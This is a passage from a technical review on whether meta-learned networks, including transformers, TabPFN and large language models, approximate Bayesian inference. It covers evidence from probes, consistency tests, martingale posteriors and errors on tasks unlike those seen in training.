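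Mikulik and colleagues gave the network and the exact agent the same observations, and reduced the network's memory to the number of dimensions the exact agent uses. They then trained another network, with three hidden layers, to translate the states of one into states of the other. The output error measures the difference between the forecast made from the original state and the forecast the other makes from the translated state. The table gives medians over ten trained networks, in nats.

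| Data | Prior | Total divergence from exact forecasts, untrained | Same, trained | Output error, network state translated to exact state | Output error, exact state translated to network state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | uniform | 3.18 | 0.006 | 0.0006 | 0.030 |
| Coin | mostly tails | 6.08 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.156 |
| Three categories | uniform | 3.76 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Normal, variance 1 | mean near 0 | 9.85 | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.111 |
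| Normal, variance 0.2 | mean near 1 | 25.3 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.746 |

The exact agent therefore simulated the networks well, but the networks did not always simulate the exact agent. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks' summaries are sufficient but not minimal. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they put the exact agent in the same state. They may put the network in two different states, and a translation from the exact agent's single state cannot produce both. Training does not push the network to merge the two states, because they lead to the same forecast. The method may also add to the error, because it sets the network's remaining dimensions to their average values.

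The low output errors when translating from the network to the exact agent are only limited evidence of similar structure. If the translation recovers the exact agent's state, the resulting output is the exact forecast, so the test only repeats the comparison of forecasts. Recovering the state may not be difficult either. In the bandit tasks, translation often worked about as well for untrained networks as for trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect, in which a large random recurrent network moves to a different state for every input sequence and so preserves the whole sequence. A flexible translator can then compute the counts from that state. In the prediction tasks, however, training reduced the error of the translated state for the uniform coin from 0.34 to 0.03.

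The results show that the trained memory contains enough information for the exact forecast and that the network uses it almost optimally. They do not show that the memory stores counts compactly or that the network updates it as the exact agent does.

The conference reviewers of Mikulik and colleagues' paper had similar reservations. One asked why anyone would expect the networks not to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and wanted experiments that could rule out an alternative. This reviewer also suspected that the failed translations reflected accidental patterns in the training data, which could cause errors on new kinds of task. Another could not tell whether the structural match came from the recurrent network or from the powerful translator. A third thought that success on a two-option bandit after 100 million training steps was little evidence about problems without a known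 solution, and called the amount of training "eye-watering".

One reviewer also asked for a comparison with agents that see only the last few observations. The published paper includes such agents, and they performed much worse with short windows. This confirms that the tasks require memory, but it does not show how much the translator contributed.

### The order in which networks learn

How a forecast improves as data arrive gives a different kind of evidence. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared trained recurrent networks with ordinary networks that learn a single task by gradient descent. In the first experiment, the output y is Wx plus a little noise, where W is an unknown matrix. W stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values.

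A two-layer network with ordinary gradient training learns the directions with large singular values first. It took about 9 times as long to learn a direction whose singular value was 50 times smaller. The meta-learned network took 1.05 times as long to learn the weaker direction as the stronger one, and it needed roughly a thousandth as much data overall as the ordinary network.

Exact Bayesian regression also learns all directions together. If the rows of X are the inputs seen so far, those of Y are the outputs, and σ² is the noise variance, the posterior mean is

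(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY

Apart from noise, Y is X multiplied by the unknown matrix. The fraction of the matrix that the formula recovers therefore depends on the inputs and the noise, but not on the singular values. With five-dimensional inputs drawn equally from all directions and almost no noise, the formula recovers on average a fifth of the matrix in every direction from one observation, two fifths from two, and nearly all of it from five.

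Training across tasks, not the recurrent architecture, changed the order in which the network learned the directions. When Rabinowitz trained the same kind of recurrent network on one regression problem, it still learned the large directions first.

Two further experiments gave similar results. In one, the unknown function was a sum of five waves with different frequencies. An ordinary network took 6.4 times as long to learn the highest frequency as the lowest, while the meta-learned network took 1.5 times as long. In the other, the right action depended on which of five contexts the agent was in. An ordinary network took about 400 times as long to learn its last context as its first, because progress in one context interfered with the others. The ratio was 4.3 for a single meta-learned network and 3.9 when each context had its own meta-learned network. A Bayesian learner that knew the contexts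 were independent would show no difference between learning them together and learning them separately.

Early in the outer loop's training, however, the network for the waves could infer only the low frequencies within a task, and the network for the contexts still suffered from interference. In the linear problem, the network initially handled small singular values better than large ones. A partly trained network may therefore be close to the exact answer for some parts of a task and far from it for others.

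These experiments compare the course of learning with Bayesian inference, mostly qualitatively. They show that the inner loop is not just a faster version of ordinary gradient training, but many internal calculations could produce the same learning curves.

### A solver made of attention layers

Kang and colleagues describe one such calculation in full, in which they chose a transformer's weights so that it makes Gaussian process predictions. As given earlier, the variance at a new location x is the prior variance minus kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k, where k now stands for the covariances between the context and x. The mean is kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ Y, where Y is the list of observed labels. The network therefore has to multiply kᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ by a list of numbers v, which is Y for the mean and k for the variance.

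Inverting the matrix directly would be difficult for attention layers, but a simple iteration reaches the same result. Start with u = 0 at every location and repeat

u(x) ← (1 − ησ²) u(x) + η Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x) (vᵢ − u(xᵢ))

where η is the step size and the sum runs over the context points. The difference vᵢ − u(xᵢ) is what the current estimate fails to explain at point i. Each step spreads these differences to nearby locations, with the covariances as weights.

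Attention suits this because it also updates each point by a weighted sum over other points. In the construction, the attention weight between two points is their prior covariance. A direct connection from one layer to the next supplies the term −ησ²u(x). The first layer gives every context point its covariance with x, and each later layer performs one step for the mean and one for the variance in parallel.

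Suppose there is one context point with label 1, and we want a forecast at the same location. The prior variance there is 1, the noise variance is 0.25 and the step size is 0.5. The first step gives a mean of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.875 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.69. Since k is also 1 here, subtracting the same values of u from 1.25, the prior variance plus the noise variance, gives the forecast variance.

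| Steps | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| exact | 0.80 | 0.45 |

Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.375, so after ten steps it is below 0.0001. In general, Kang and colleagues prove that the error in the mean and variance is at most a constant times

e^(−(1−ρ)L), with ρ = 1 − η(λ + σ²)

where L is the number of layers and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The error therefore shrinks exponentially with depth, at a rate determined by the slowest part of the calculation. The step size must also be small enough for the largest eigenvalue, or the iteration diverges. That eigenvalue grows with the number of context points, which matters for contexts longer than those in training.

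A small final network then converts the mean μ and variance τ into bins. It computes μ/τ and −1/(2τ), and gives a bin with midpoint z the score

zμ/τ − z²/(2τ)

This is the logarithm of the normal density at z, up to a constant. A softmax removes the constant and turns the scores into probabilities. In the example, the bin at 0.8 has a score of 0.71 and the bin at 0 has a score of 0, so the bin at 0.8 gets about twice the probability. Using bins adds the error discussed earlier.

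This network computes only the two numbers needed for the prediction at x, without ever representing a posterior over functions. Predicting at another location requires a separate calculation.

To test the theory, the researchers also varied the number of layers from 2 to 32 in their experiment on bins, which had linear regression and Gaussian process tasks. In one version, the weights had to follow the construction, with only a few free values. In the other, training could set every weight that is not zero in the construction. The distance from the exact forecast fell with depth in both tasks, but roughly as a power law rather than exponentially. A plausible reason is that different parts of the calculation converge at different speeds. The theorem describes the slowest part, while the measured error combines all of them.

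The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but Kang and colleagues state that ordinary training need not find them. Their experiments do not establish whether it does, because even the freer transformers kept the construction's pattern of zeros and because many kinds of network improve with depth. They cite other researchers' proofs that, for a transformer with one attention layer and a linear regression task, the weights with the lowest loss carry out one step of a form of gradient descent. Deeper networks trained on richer priors have no such guarantee, so researchers have to examine them directly.

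### Reading beliefs out of trained transformers

The usual tool is a *linear probe*, a linear formula fitted to predict a chosen quantity from a network's internal values. It can compute much less on its own than the translator used by Mikulik and colleagues, so its success is better evidence of what the network itself computes.

Zhang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers to predict the next value in artificial sequences. For coin tosses, normal data and exponential data, probes closely recovered the sufficient statistics. This is unsurprising for coin tosses, because after a fixed number of tosses the number of heads can be calculated from the forecast. For normal data, the probe also recovered the spread, which the transformer did not need for its best single guess. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer infers the sufficient statistics. But an internal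 vector can also retain unneeded information, as Mikulik and colleagues' untrained networks did, and Zhang and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained transformer.

After ten values, a probe could recover the tenth exactly from the vector but the first nine only roughly, which suggests that the vector holds a summary of the data rather than a full record. But a transformer can still look up earlier values at their own positions, so there is little need for its latest vector to store them.

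A stricter test uses tasks in which the unknown changes over time. Suppose coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.2. Either coin is equally likely to be used first, and after each toss someone secretly swaps them with probability 0.1. The counts of heads and tails are no longer sufficient, because recent tosses matter more. The probability that coin A is now in use is 0.43 after heads then tails, and 0.57 after tails then heads. This probability is the *belief state*, the posterior over the hidden state given everything observed so far. This process, which produces visible symbols from a changing hidden state, is a *hidden Markov model*.

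For such a model with four hidden states and 64 symbols, Zhang and colleagues' probe read out the belief about the next state with 91% accuracy. It read out a related quantity, the state given by the single most likely path, with at most 81% accuracy.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared architectures on tasks with known exact answers. In one task, each sequence reveals a random pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. The exact forecast for a new input is uniform over the outputs not yet used, and a small transformer came within 0.0008 nats of it. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the transformer could not have memorised them.

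For hidden Markov models, Agarwal and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and a total variation distance of 0.018. These figures cannot both be right, since a divergence that small allows an average distance of at most 0.0074. The differences between architectures are much larger than this discrepancy. When a network had to recall which of 16 symbols was paired with a given cue, the transformer was right every time, Mamba (a newer recurrent design) 97.8% of the time, and an LSTM 0.5% of the time, which is chance level. They conclude that LSTMs can accumulate a fixed summary, such as counts, but fail when the belief has to follow a changing state or when they must look up an earlier item.

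*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) finds that attention in small trained transformers performs a restricted form of belief updating, which explains the geometric patterns in their internal values. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies a transformer trained on more realistic text, which was influenced by a hidden variable with eight states. A linear formula, fitted on 4,000 documents and tested on 1,000 others, recovered an ideal observer's belief from the transformer's internal values, though with added noise.

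Large language models are a harder test because nobody trained them on these particular processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. At the best layer, linear probes explained 83% to 99% of the variation in the belief state. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs or replaced them with random ones, the probes explained almost nothing.

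A network that represents only its next forecast could also get a high score. With the two coins, the probability of heads is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the belief in coin A, so a linear probe that can read one can always read the other. Most of the 40 processes avoid this problem because different beliefs can lead to the same next forecast. On these processes, the models' internal values contained more information about the belief than the forecast does. On the processes where belief and forecast are equivalent, the probes correctly found no extra information.

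Balcells and colleagues also changed the internal values that the probe had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the change preserved the right belief, and became much worse when it inserted an unrelated one. The models therefore use this information, which the probe alone could not show, but they do not use it fully. The final forecasts of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically only as accurate as those of a forecaster that knows the process but sees just the last three to five symbols. In most cases, a simple readout from an intermediate layer did better than the model's final forecasts.

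The probes in this experiment measure only part of the inference. A model given an unfamiliar process has to infer both which process it is and which hidden state the process is in. The researchers calculated the target belief from the true process and fitted their probes after at least 15,000 symbols, when the forecasts had stopped improving. The probes therefore test for a belief about the hidden state once the model has largely identified the process. They do not test for a posterior over the identity of the process, which corresponds to the unknown θ in the insect and coin examples.

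## Whether the predictions fit together and imply a posterior

We can look for a posterior by probing a network's internal values or by comparing its forecasts with each other. Forecasts from a single posterior must be consistent in certain ways. Training does not enforce this consistency, because the log loss scores each forecast separately. Exact forecasts would be consistent anyway, but a network whose forecasts for a coin are slightly too high after four tosses and slightly too low after five can have a very low loss even though no prior implies both forecasts.

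### Three conditions

Forecasts are *order-invariant*, or exchangeable, if they give a sequence of outcomes the same probability in any order. Bruno de Finetti proved that forecasts are order-invariant for sequences of every length exactly when they match those of a Bayesian who has a prior over θ and treats the observations as independent given θ. Order-invariant forecasts therefore imply a posterior, even if nobody wrote down a prior.

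*Joint and marginal predictions* agree if summing the joint probabilities of two outcomes over one of them gives the direct forecast of the other. The *martingale property* requires the current forecast to equal the average of the possible forecasts after the next observation, weighted by the current probability of each outcome. Order-invariant forecasts always have this property because, in the case of a coin, the next toss and the one after it must be equally likely to land heads.

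After three heads in four tosses, the exact forecast of heads is 2/3. It rises to 5/7 if the next toss is heads and falls to 4/7 if it is tails. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3

so the exact rule passes. Now suppose a network sharpens the exact forecast by squaring the probabilities of heads and tails and rescaling them to sum to one. It forecasts 0.80, but its average forecast after one more toss is 0.82.

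| Rule | Forecast of heads | After another head | After a tail | Average of the next forecasts | Heads, then tails | Tails, then heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.667 | 0.714 | 0.571 | 0.667 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Observed frequency | 0.750 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.750 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Sharpened | 0.800 | 0.862 | 0.640 | 0.818 | 0.110 | 0.128 |

The sharpened rule depends only on the counts of heads and tails, not on the order of past tosses, but it still gives different probabilities to the same future tosses in different orders. A network that treats its context as an unordered set can therefore fail the test of order invariance. Predicting the observed frequency passes the test but is less accurate than the exact rule, so consistent forecasts can still come from the wrong prior.

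### Uncertainty about the task and noise in the outcome

Uncertainty about the task, which statisticians call *epistemic*, contributes 1.16 to the insect forecast's variance of 5.16. Noise in the outcome, which they call *aleatoric*, contributes the other 4. Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate.

A single forecast combines uncertainty about the species mean with variation between individuals. A biologist who knew that the mean was 13.77 cm and that individuals varied with a variance of 5.16 would make the same forecast for the next insect as one who was still unsure of the mean, but would have nothing to learn from further specimens.

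The difference appears in joint predictions. Two future insects from the same species share the unknown mean, so their lengths have a covariance of 1.16. The exact standard deviation of the average length of 100 future insects is therefore 1.10 cm, whereas treating the 100 forecasts as independent would give 0.23 cm. Prior-data fitted networks usually predict each hidden value separately, so users who need a joint prediction have to draw one value from the forecast, add it to the context and request the next forecast.

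A joint prediction of two coin tosses is enough to find the variance of the posterior. The exact probability of two more heads is 2/3 × 5/7 = 0.476. Subtracting the square of the single-toss forecast, (2/3)² = 0.444, leaves 0.032, the posterior variance of the coin's bias. This works only if the forecasts are consistent.

### Tests on language models

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests whether language models have the martingale property. In its example, a drug company has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds invented patients, the conclusion depends on how many it invents, even though they contain no new evidence.

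They tested six models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, on artificial data. In one experiment, a model received the results of 50 flips of a coin with a heads probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and generated either 25 or 100 more. The researchers checked whether the average outcome changed along the generated sequence, and whether each outcome was related in the same way to outcomes soon after it and to those much later. They ran the same procedure on an exact Bayesian model to estimate how much variation to expect by chance.

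With 25 generated tosses, most results fell within the expected range, though GPT-4's were often outside it. Failures were more common with 100 tosses. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, which used 100 observations and 50 generated values. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on descriptions of patients with a symptom and a disease, both failed.

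As the models saw more tosses, epistemic uncertainty shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The short sequences are the better evidence for this because, as the researchers point out, a model that goes wrong with a small probability at each step will probably go wrong somewhere in a long sequence. With a probability of 1% per step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100.

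The conclusion also assumes that the model should treat the data as exchangeable. In the earlier example of two coins that someone secretly swaps, the exact forecast after tails and then heads is 0.54 for the next toss and 0.53 for the one after. An exact Bayesian who expects swaps would therefore fail the test too. A failure refutes the claim that a model applies Bayes' rule to data it treats as exchangeable, but not every Bayesian account of its behaviour. It is reasonable for a model trained on ordinary text to allow for changes within a sequence.

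The tested models date from 2020 to 2023, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. In later experiments on newer open models, Balcells and colleagues found information about beliefs that the final forecasts only partly used, which could produce inconsistencies of this kind.

### Tests on networks for tables

Networks such as TabPFN train on exchangeable data, which gives more reason to expect consistency from them. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?*, Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues (2026) tested six of these networks on ten classification data sets, and four of the six on seven regression data sets. They chose two related columns in each table and made two comparisons.

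For example, a table of wines might have columns for quality and colour. The first comparison predicts a bottle's quality in two ways. One removes the colour column from the table. The other predicts quality once as if the bottle were red and once as if it were white, then averages the two predictions, weighted by the network's own probabilities for each colour. The second comparison builds the joint distribution of quality and colour twice, once by predicting colour first and once by predicting quality first. If both orders give the same joint distribution, the two quality predictions in the first comparison must also agree, but they can agree even when the joint distributions differ.

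Every network failed both comparisons on every data set. The table shows the total variation distance in the first comparison for two of the networks.

| Data set | TabPFN-3, average | TabPFN-3, worst row | TabFM, average | TabFM, worst row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.027 | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.19 |
| Car | 0.051 | 0.54 | 0.017 | 0.18 |
| Wine | 0.021 | 0.66 | 0.009 | 0.43 |
| Diamonds | 0.028 | 0.37 | 0.031 | 0.76 |

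The averages are small, but a few rows have very large discrepancies. For one wine, TabPFN-3's two forecasts gave some set of quality ratings probabilities that differed by 0.66. Order mattered more in regression, where the average distance between TabICLv2's two joint distributions ranged from 0.16 to 0.48.

More accurate networks were not reliably more consistent, although TabFM, the highest-ranked network on a public benchmark, was the most consistent classifier. Training on the reverse prediction did not help either. TabDPT, which learns by predicting each column from the others, was among the less consistent networks when the order changed.

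Klötergens and colleagues prove that each squared distance is at most the sum of two KL divergences from the true distribution to the network's forecasts. For the worst bottle of wine, the forecasts involved must therefore have a combined excess loss of at least 0.66² = 0.44 nats. This bound is useful because it doesn't require knowing the true distribution.

However, the excess loss may not be amortisation error, because an exact Bayesian can also fail these comparisons. Suppose each row of a table records two tosses of the same coin, under a uniform prior, and the only complete row is heads, tails. We want to forecast the first toss in the next row. If we remove the second column, one head remains and the exact probability of heads is 2/3. If we instead start by predicting the second toss from its own column, which contains only a tail, its probability of heads is 1/3. Given the whole table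 and that second toss, the probability that the first toss is heads is 3/5 after heads and 2/5 after tails. Weighted by the forecast of the second toss, these average to 7/15, or about 0.47.

Each step applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to different data. The distance of 0.20 comes from the small context, which may also cause part of the distances for real networks. Klötergens and colleagues use these comparisons because current networks can't accept a context with a column that the new row lacks. If a network fails them, its forecasts differ from the true distribution, and a joint prediction depends on how the user builds it. A failure does not refute the martingale property, as they acknowledge, or show that the network departs from Bayes' rule.

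Filling in a missing entry with the network's own predictions can therefore give a different forecast than deleting the column would.

### Recovering a posterior by simulating data

If we could toss a coin forever, we would learn its bias from the share of heads. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2023) used this idea in *Martingale Posterior Distributions* to obtain a posterior from forecasts alone. For example, after three heads in four tosses, a program simulates a fifth toss with a 2/3 probability of heads, updates the forecast, simulates a sixth, and continues for thousands of tosses. The final share of heads is one draw from the posterior. Repeating the simulation many times from the same four tosses gives the full distribution, which has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

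Aswadi, Ma and Wei applied this method to small transformers in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026). They trained one on coin tosses, with a uniform prior over each coin's probability of heads, and gave it 32 tosses with 5 heads. The distribution of simulated shares of heads closely matched the exact posterior, whose mean is 0.18. Simulations that started with no tosses recovered the uniform prior. Unlike a probe, the method needs neither the network's internal values nor the correct answer.

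The method's weakness is that the simulated future must behave like exchangeable data in the long run. Aswadi and colleagues also trained a transformer on only eight linear regression tasks. The simulations recovered the prior over those eight tasks, but for data from other tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither of the two candidates they had calculated. They could not tell whether the network's posterior differed from both candidates or the method had failed to recover it.

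TabPFN predicts only one column, so it cannot simulate complete rows alone. *TabMGP* (Ng, Fong and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the inputs of each new row at random from the existing rows, uses TabPFN to generate the outcome, and adds the row to the table. It then calculates the quantity of interest, such as a regression coefficient, from the extended table. This quantity need not be a parameter of the prior used to train TabPFN.

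Plots by Ng and colleagues suggest that TabPFN does not quite have the martingale property, or even a weaker version of it. The estimates still stabilized as the simulated tables grew, and the intervals contained the true value about as often as intended. Ng and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is sufficient but not necessary for a useful posterior.

Under the sharpened coin rule, the share of heads settles in every simulation, but the resulting posterior rules out every coin that can land both ways. After three heads in four tosses, about 94% of simulations eventually produce only heads and the other 6% only tails. It is therefore also essential to check, as Ng and colleagues recommend, whether intervals contain the true value often enough and whether the posterior narrows around that value as real data accumulate.

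Nagler and Rügamer (2025) also found that TabPFN lacks the martingale property, so they more cautiously used it only for the first forecast. They then updated that forecast with a copula, a formula that describes how variables depend on each other, which they chose so that the updates have the property exactly.

Fortini, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Uncertainty Decomposition in TabPFN*, avoid simulation altogether. They feed the real data to the network one row at a time and record Δ_k, the change in a forecast probability after row k. With n rows, they estimate the posterior variance of that probability as

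(1/n²) Σ k² Δ_k²

For a coin with 50 heads in 100 tosses, the calculation gives a standard deviation of about 0.05, close to the exact value. The changes shrink as data accumulate, and the factor k² compensates for this. The calculation requires n forward passes, and the rows are shuffled first because their order affects the result.

In a later version of their paper, they compared 95% intervals on simulated problems with ten input variables, repeating each experiment 50 times. The bootstrap in the table reruns TabPFN on randomly resampled rows.

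| Method | Linear, 200 rows: coverage (width) | Linear, 1,000 rows | Poisson, 200 rows | Poisson, 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortini and colleagues | 0.97 (0.39) | 1.00 (0.25) | 0.87 (0.07) | 0.98 (0.10) |
| Bootstrap | 0.93 (0.42) | 0.91 (0.30) | 0.90 (0.13) | 0.85 (0.10) |
| Nagler and Rügamer | 0.98 (0.85) | 1.00 (0.55) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.07 (0.00) |

The copula method has an exact martingale property, but it gave wide intervals on the linear problem and failed on the Poisson problem, where the outcomes are counts. The property didn't guarantee good intervals, because the copula can describe the data poorly.

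In regions far from any observed data, the method of Fortini and colleagues reports low epistemic uncertainty, even though data from those regions could be very informative. This happens because TabPFN's class probabilities there become nearly equal and change little as rows arrive.

It also relies on theoretical conditions that nobody has confirmed for TabPFN. An earlier test on TabPFN was inconclusive because of simulation noise. Results from two small transformers trained on coin flips were consistent with the conditions in the later version of the paper, but not with the stricter conditions in the first version.

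### Whether predictions are enough for an explanation

Binz and colleagues argue that a meta-learned model can replace the corresponding Bayesian model in cognitive science, since it can reproduce any behaviour that the Bayesian model captures. Several commentators disagree in responses published with the article. Székely and Orbán object that Binz and colleagues compare the two kinds of model only by their predictive distributions. Bayesian models also contain latent variables, which describe how the data might have arisen and which researchers can test as hypotheses.

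*Probabilistic Programming versus Meta Learning as Models of Cognition* (2024) adds that the usual meta-learning setup requires researchers to model thinking as sequence prediction. It proposes writing models as programs that make random choices instead. These programs can include neural networks but keep an explicit structure.

The species with two sexes illustrates the disagreement. One Bayesian model explains the two peaks in length by sex, and another by age, with young insects of about 10 cm and adults of about 20 cm. If both models assign the same probabilities to all lengths, a network trained on data from either learns the same forecasts. Simulating future lengths recovers the two peaks but not their cause. To find the cause, a biologist has to examine the insects, and the Bayesian models specify what to look for.

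The objection is therefore right about explanation, but it doesn't favour Bayesian models as much as it may seem. A researcher can't tell the two Bayesian models apart from length data alone either. A researcher who has written a simulator with sex as a variable can also train a network to output the probability that an insect is female, using the amortised posterior estimation described earlier. The explanation then comes from the simulator. A network trained on a database with no explicit model provides no such explanation, which is a drawback of the approach that Binz and colleagues recommend when nobody can write down a prior.

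### Whether uncertainty about the weights is a category error

Another dispute is about measuring uncertainty by varying a network's weights. In the first version of their paper, Fortini and colleagues call this a "category error" for TabPFN. They argue that because the weights w belong to the trained network and the unknowns θ belong to the user's task, a distribution over w does not describe the user's uncertainty about θ.

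Hülskamp and colleagues reply that this conflates uncertainty about the task, which remains even if the network is perfect, with uncertainty about the network, which arises because separate training runs give different forecasts. Methods that examine a single fixed network cannot detect the second kind.

In the insect example, suppose one network centres its forecast on 13.7 cm and another on 13.9 cm. The 0.2 cm difference comes from their training. Measuring more specimens reduces the posterior variance of 1.16 but won't necessarily bring the two forecasts closer. Averaging more networks gives no more information about the species mean.

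Fortini and colleagues are right that uncertainty about the weights cannot replace a posterior over the task. With unlimited simulated data, an ordinary Bayesian posterior over the weights would concentrate on those with the lowest loss, but the biologist would be as unsure about the species as before. Hülskamp and colleagues prevent this by choosing an effective amount of training data, so the width of their distribution over weights depends partly on that choice.

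But they use that distribution to improve forecasts and detect amortisation error, not to infer θ, so the criticism that this is a category error does not apply to their work. A user needs both kinds of uncertainty to know how far to trust a forecast, and adding simulated rows to a single network's context measures only the uncertainty about the task, as that network represents it.

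## Tasks unlike those seen in training

Aitchison's theorem covers only tasks drawn from the prior that generated the training data. Real tasks come from other distributions, and on them a network can fail in ways that Markov chain Monte Carlo and variational inference do not.

### One wrong prior, three methods

Suppose again that insect species average 15 cm, while the prior has the correct spread but puts the average at 10 cm. The exact forecast under this prior has the right width but the wrong centre. The extra log loss falls from 0.96 nats before any measurement to 0.040 nats after three and 0.0006 nats after thirty, because the prior's weight in the forecast shrinks as data accumulate.

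Sampling and variational inference have the same loss if they approximate the posterior well. Even on unusual data, they still target the posterior under the user's model. If three insects average 100 cm, Bayes' rule centres the forecast on 88 cm, and a sampler finds that answer even though the prior gives such a species almost no probability. The forecast may be poor, but it follows from assumptions that the biologist can inspect and change.

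A network trained on the same prior has practically never received lengths near 100 cm, so its output there depends on how the architecture extends what it learned from ordinary lengths. Hülskamp and colleagues tested this with their classifiers by multiplying the inputs by 1.5, 2 and 3. The rule that generated the labels was independent of the inputs, so the exact prediction under the training prior was still the right target, and their sampler could still approximate it. With 64 or more observations, the network fell further behind the sampler as the multiplier increased. The choice of table sizes in training, which had mattered little on ordinary inputs, also made more difference.

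Even exact inference can predict poorly when the prior excludes the true task. Nagler proves that, under regularity conditions, the exact prediction converges to that of the allowed task closest to the true one in forward KL divergence. For the species whose males average 10 cm and females 20 cm, a prior might allow only bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 cm. As the biologist measures more insects, the forecast then approaches a bell curve centred on 15 cm, which is 2.75 nats worse than the true distribution.

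The inputs can mislead exact inference too. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, show that common priors for tables link the distribution of the inputs to the rule that generates the labels. Suppose a simulator makes insect length increase with temperature only for species from warm places. A list of warm collection sites is evidence for an increasing relationship before anyone has measured an insect. Rows without labels improve the forecast if the link is real, but if it is not, the posterior can favour tasks that fit the inputs well and the labels badly. The effect of the new inputs disappears once the context determines the task.

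### Splitting the error on real tasks

Hülskamp and colleagues divide the error of a network in use into five terms. Let λ be the share of real tasks that the prior could have produced, perhaps with different frequencies. The network's extra loss, compared with a forecaster who knows each task, is

coverage + λ (amortisation + context + transport) + (1 − λ) off-support

The amortisation and context errors are the ones defined earlier, both averaged over the training prior. The others describe the mismatch:

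- Coverage error is the average divergence from each real task to the closest task the prior allows. It is zero for tasks the prior can produce.
- Transport error is the change in loss that arises because possible tasks occur with different frequencies than in training. Formally, it is the covariance, under the training prior, between how over-represented a task is in use and the network's extra loss on it.
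- Off-support error applies to tasks the prior cannot produce. It is the network's loss minus the loss of the closest allowed task.

Suppose that 90% of the species a biologist meets have normally distributed lengths, with species means centred on 15 cm instead of 10 cm. The other 10% have the two sexes described above. The biologist measures three insects of each species and uses a network that reproduces the exact forecast under the training prior.

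| Term | Error where it applies (nats) | Share of species | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2.75 | 10% | 0.275 |
| Amortisation | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Context | 0.127 | 90% | 0.115 |
| Transport | 0.040 | 90% | 0.036 |
| Off-support | 0.073 | 10% | 0.007 |

The total is 0.433 nats, and training this network better would not reduce it. A tenth of the species causes nearly two thirds of it through the coverage error, which only a different prior can reduce.

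Transport and off-support errors can also be negative. If nearly every species had a mean within a millimetre of 10 cm, the transport error would be −0.015 nats, because the prior is most accurate there. If a network responded to the two-sex species with a wide bell curve, centred on 15 cm with a standard deviation of 5.1 cm, the off-support error would be −1.81 nats. Training does little to prevent this response, because only about one training context in 4,000 has three lengths as far apart as 10, 20 and 20 cm.

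Nobody has yet measured these terms for networks used on real tables. Hülskamp and colleagues note that several groups have tried to score priors by comparing simulated tables with real ones, with limited success. They think this is difficult partly because coverage, transport and off-support errors need different remedies.

### Networks trained on a fixed set of tasks

A negative off-support error means that a network does better on a task with zero probability under its prior than the closest task in that prior would. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear evidence of this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on M linear regression tasks, each defined by eight weights drawn from a normal distribution. The M tasks stayed the same throughout training, but the examples were always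 new.

Two exact rules can be used for comparison. The finite rule uses the M training tasks as its prior and averages their regression weights, giving more influence to tasks that fit the context better. By Aitchison's argument, applied to squared error, no other rule has a lower training loss than the finite rule. The wide rule uses the whole normal distribution as its prior, which gives ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks the weights towards zero.

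The two rules can give very different forecasts on a new task. Suppose a network has trained on only five insect species, with means of 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 cm, and thirty insects of a new species average 13.2 cm. The finite rule centres its forecast on 13.9 cm because it assigns nearly all the probability to the 14 cm species. The wide rule, which uses the original normal prior, centres its forecast on 13.15 cm.

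With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers matched the finite rule and did badly on new tasks. With more training tasks, they moved away from it. At 32,768, they predicted new tasks as well as ridge regression, while the finite rule was still clearly worse. Their loss on the training tasks was higher than the finite rule's.

Raventós and colleagues then gave the transformers more examples of each task, which should push a network towards the finite rule. It did so below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks, but above that threshold it pushed the transformers towards ridge regression. Imprecise memory of the training tasks does not explain the result. The researchers replaced each task in the finite rule with a small normal distribution, whose width they tuned for new tasks, and the transformer still did better than this modified rule.

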